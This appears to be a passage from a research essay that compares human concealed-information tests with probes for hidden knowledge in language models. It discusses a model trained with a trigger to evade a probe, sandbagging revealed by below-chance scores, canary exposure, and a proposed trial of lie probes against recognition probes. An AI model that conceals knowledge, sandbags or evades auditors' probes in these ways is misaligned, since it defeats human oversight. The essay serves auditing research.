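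The direction also transfers well to other datasets. When Dingeto fitted it to the hazardous questions in WMDP, it scored 0.815 on general exam questions and 0.900 on school science, so it does not depend on a quirk of one dataset. It could still depend on a quirk that all three datasets share, such as exam writers' habit of making correct answers longer. But a method that used only the text of the options scored just 0.30 on the general exam questions, so wording probably explains little of the result there.

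A harder objection is that the models were always answering a question. A model that has to give the right answer, or avoid it, must first work out which option is right. The probe may be detecting that step instead of a reaction that would occur whenever the item appeared. The students who saw the word "earrings" on a screen did not have to answer anything, and their P300 still rose. The distinction hardly matters for exam questions, but it would matter for a secret that a model can refuse to discuss without ever retrieving it. Researchers could check by giving the model the same options in an unrelated task, such as sorting them alphabetically, and seeing whether the critical item still stands out.

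The human response is also hard to control, though not impossible. According to Ben-Shakhar, the most effective trick is to strengthen the response to the foils, for example by biting one's tongue or recalling an exciting memory. In two experiments, mental tricks of this kind made skin conductance less accurate but did not affect the breathing measure.

Developers can prepare a model for a test more thoroughly than any police suspect can prepare, by training the response away. Dingeto trained a version of gemma-2-9b to answer correctly only after a trigger, and penalised it if the probe could pick out the correct option when the trigger was missing. With the trigger, the model still answered 71% of the questions it knew. Without it, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.34, barely above the 0.31 for unknown questions, and more complex probes did no better.

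### Knowledge that innocent models share

Recognising the coat is incriminating because few innocent people know about it. An exam answer is more like a detail that has leaked to everyone, so recognising it shows what a model can do but not what it intends.

Comparing the recognised answer with the given one helps, but models with no reason to hide anything also fail to give answers they recognise. Gekhman and colleagues paired correct answers to a question with incorrect ones and measured a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. They scored the answers once with a classifier on the model's activations and once with the best method based on its output probabilities. Across three such models, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the output-based method. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama,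 so a discrepancy that would look suspicious in one model may be normal in another.

The symptom validity test, an older test that Ben-Shakhar also describes, gives better evidence that someone is avoiding the truth. The examiner asks a person who denies knowing the critical items to guess them. Someone who doesn't know them will guess correctly at about the rate expected by chance, but someone who does finds it hard to guess at random and may be correct less often than that.

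The same reasoning works on a model's answers. A model that guesses at random has only a 0.3% chance of getting all of 20 four-option questions wrong. The model that Dingeto trained to evade his probe chose the correct option only 11% of the time without the trigger. Random guessing would score that low on 100 questions less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the model must still have been using the correct answer somewhere. This test would miss a sandbagging model that kept its score at 25% or imitated a weaker model. Even a score far below chance doesn't show why the model avoided the correct answers.

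An auditor does not always need to show intent. A developer checking whether unlearning worked only needs to know whether the knowledge remains, so it doesn't matter whether the model could have acquired it innocently. Some facts are also incriminating for a model, as the coat is for a burglar, because the model could have learned them from only one source.

### Controls that police examiners lack

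An auditor may be able to test an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the suspicious training, as in the Corvane example, whereas an examiner cannot test the suspect as he was before the burglary.

The comparison works only if the checkpoint lacks the hidden behaviour. Ashok and colleagues could reasonably label the unaltered base models as honest when training their concealment detectors, because they had added the concealment themselves. An outside auditor may not know when a hidden behaviour began. If the checkpoint already had it, subtracting one set of scores from the other will remove the evidence.

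Training also changes a model in ways that have nothing to do with the secret. The auditor therefore needs a second control, a copy of the same checkpoint given an equal amount of harmless training. If the control's scores move as much as the suspect model's, she has detected the effects of training in general, not knowledge of the secret.

A model also starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one, so an auditor can present four options in all 24 possible orders, or run two different tests without one affecting the other. A person's responses weaken with repetition, and each question may reveal what the police suspect. Using every order removes the effects of order, but the 24 versions still count as only one question.

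Finally, an auditor can use far more foils. With 9,999 foils instead of four, an ignorant suspect's chance of responding most strongly to the critical item falls from 20% to 0.01%, so a single question could be convincing. It is hard to find 9,999 foils that are interchangeable with the critical item. The best solution is to choose the secret at random from the list before training begins.

### Ranking a random secret

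Privacy researchers have used such a test for years to check whether, for instance, a model trained on private emails might reveal a credit card number. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) proposed planting a random secret, called a canary, in the training data. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to that sentence and to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number.

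The planted number ranked first among a billion candidates. The model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the model would not have produced the number if it had written the most likely digit at each step, because it gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit. Ranking the candidates revealed knowledge that the model's ordinary output would not have shown.

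Carlini and colleagues summarise the rank in a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

The formula comes from counting guesses. A thief needs about 5,000 guesses on average to find a random four-digit code without the model. If he tries the codes in the model's order, he needs as many guesses as the code's rank. Each time the rank halves, exposure rises by 1. The last column below gives the chance that a random code would rank at least as high in a model that had never seen it.

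| Rank among 10,000 codes | Exposure | Chance without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 1% |
| 1,250 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

This is a recognition test, though it isn't called one, and it avoids two of the problems above. The foils are fair because any of them could have been the secret. Ambach and colleagues randomised the objects their students stole for the same reason. The measure uses the model's output probabilities, so no one has to fit a direction.

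Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* when the last column is valid. If the test flags a model whenever the secret ranks in the top k of N candidates, the false-positive rate is at most k/N. No matter how a model that has not learned the secret ranks the candidates, at most k of them can be in the top k, so a secret drawn at random has at most a k/N chance of being one of them. The bound requires that each candidate was equally likely to be the secret and that the choice did not affect the model in any other way.

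Choosing the foils after the model is trained usually breaks the first condition. If a newspaper compares an old article with articles published after training ended, the model may assign the old one a higher probability simply because its training data doesn't cover recent events.

The second condition can fail even with a random draw. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" equally likely, and that a developer then removes every extract from the books from a model's training data. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data still includes reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles. Police face the same problem when an innocent suspect has read about the murder weapon in a newspaper. A random string avoids this problem if nobody quotes it.

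A guarantee against false positives does not limit how often a test misses text the model was trained on. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planted four-digit codes in the training data of recent models. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify bank customers' queries and to end each reply with a reference code. When the code was blacked out in the customer's message, the model had to memorise it, and the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 within 16 appearances. When the code was visible in the message, the model learned to copy it, and the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, about the level expected of a model that had never seen the code.

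Exposure also depended on when a code appeared in training. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model. When it was constant and each code appeared eight times, the median exposure was 3.7 for codes that appeared early and 13.3 for those that appeared late. When the learning rate fell during training, the median was 8.8 for early codes and 1.3 for late ones. Exposure also depended on how often other codes appeared. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often.

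Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a low result from one kind of canary is not enough to show that other information is safe. The same problem arose in Lykken's study, where students walked past the chess set without noticing it. But these factors should not raise the false-positive rate, because the codes were still random.

The larger limitation is that someone must plant the secret in advance. A developer could add random codes to a collection of hazardous documents, train on it, and later check whether unlearning had pushed the codes back to an ordinary rank. But this would only measure whether the model had unlearned the codes, and the hazardous knowledge might last longer. An auditor who suspects that a finished model has a secret loyalty cannot use this method, because nobody chose that loyalty at random before training.

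### A fair trial of the two probes

With random secrets, however, researchers could compare lie probes and recognition probes properly. The identical denials in *Liars' Bench* nearly allow a fair comparison, but the lies and the honest replies follow different questions. Taking the lies from one model and the honest replies from another would not solve this, because a detector can learn to tell the models apart. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing lies and honest replies from the same model.

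A better trial could start with 50 copies of one model and 400 invented people. For each copy, the researchers would pick 200 people at random, randomly assign each a birthplace from five cities, and train the copy on texts that state those birthplaces. They would also train it on equally long texts about the other 200 people that never mention a birthplace, so that every name was equally familiar. Then they would train 25 copies to deny knowing any of the birthplaces and the other 25 to claim to know them all.

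| Reply | Ideal lie probe | Ideal recognition probe |
|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing a birthplace it learned | Lie | Recognises the city |
| Denies knowing a birthplace it never learned | No lie | Recognises none |
| Claims to know a birthplace it learned | No lie | Recognises the city |
| Claims to know a birthplace it never learned | Lie | Recognises none |

Every copy would give both true and false replies in the same words, and across the copies each person would be the subject of both true and false replies. A probe therefore could not succeed by detecting the wording, the topic or the identity of the model. The main test would be whether a probe can separate false denials from true ones. The copies that claim knowledge would then show whether each probe had detected lying or knowing. The denials alone cannot show this, because a copy that falsely denies knowing someone is both lying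 and knowing.

The researchers would have to confirm that each copy had learned its birthplaces, using tasks that depend on knowing a person's birthplace without asking for it, such as choosing which local newspaper might run a story about that person. They should do this before looking at any probe scores.

Both probes should have the same number of training examples, taken from other facts and other models. Celniak and colleagues compared the polygraph with eye-tracking by giving both tests to the same people with the same kind of items, and half the people took the polygraph first. Varying the order is unnecessary with models if each test is run in a new conversation.

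The list of five cities gives the recognition probe a hint that the lie probe does not get. To make up for this, the researchers could leave the true city off the list for a fifth of the people and count any city the recognition probe picks for them as an error. Because a probe adds nothing unless it beats simpler methods, they should also rank the cities by the model's output probabilities, as in the exposure measure, and record whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no" when asked if it told the truth.

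Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) found in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that most methods for detecting whether a model had trained on a given example performed reasonably well on average but did poorly at false-positive rates of 0.1% or less. They recommend reporting the share of true cases caught at such rates, which would be a good way to score this trial too. The trial would produce 5,000 true denials, so a rate of 0.1% would mean five false alarms, only just enough to measure. Since the replies come from 25 copies, the margin of error should reflect differences between copies as well as between replies.

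Birthplaces suit the recognition probe because anyone can list cities, so a second round should use hidden goals, with each copy secretly promoting a company drawn at random from 20. The researchers would run the recognition probe twice in this round, once with the list of companies and once with only the candidates an auditor could think of unaided. The lie probe would score the copy's denial that it had a hidden goal. In a third round, the researchers would train new copies to evade each probe and measure how much of their ability the copies lost.
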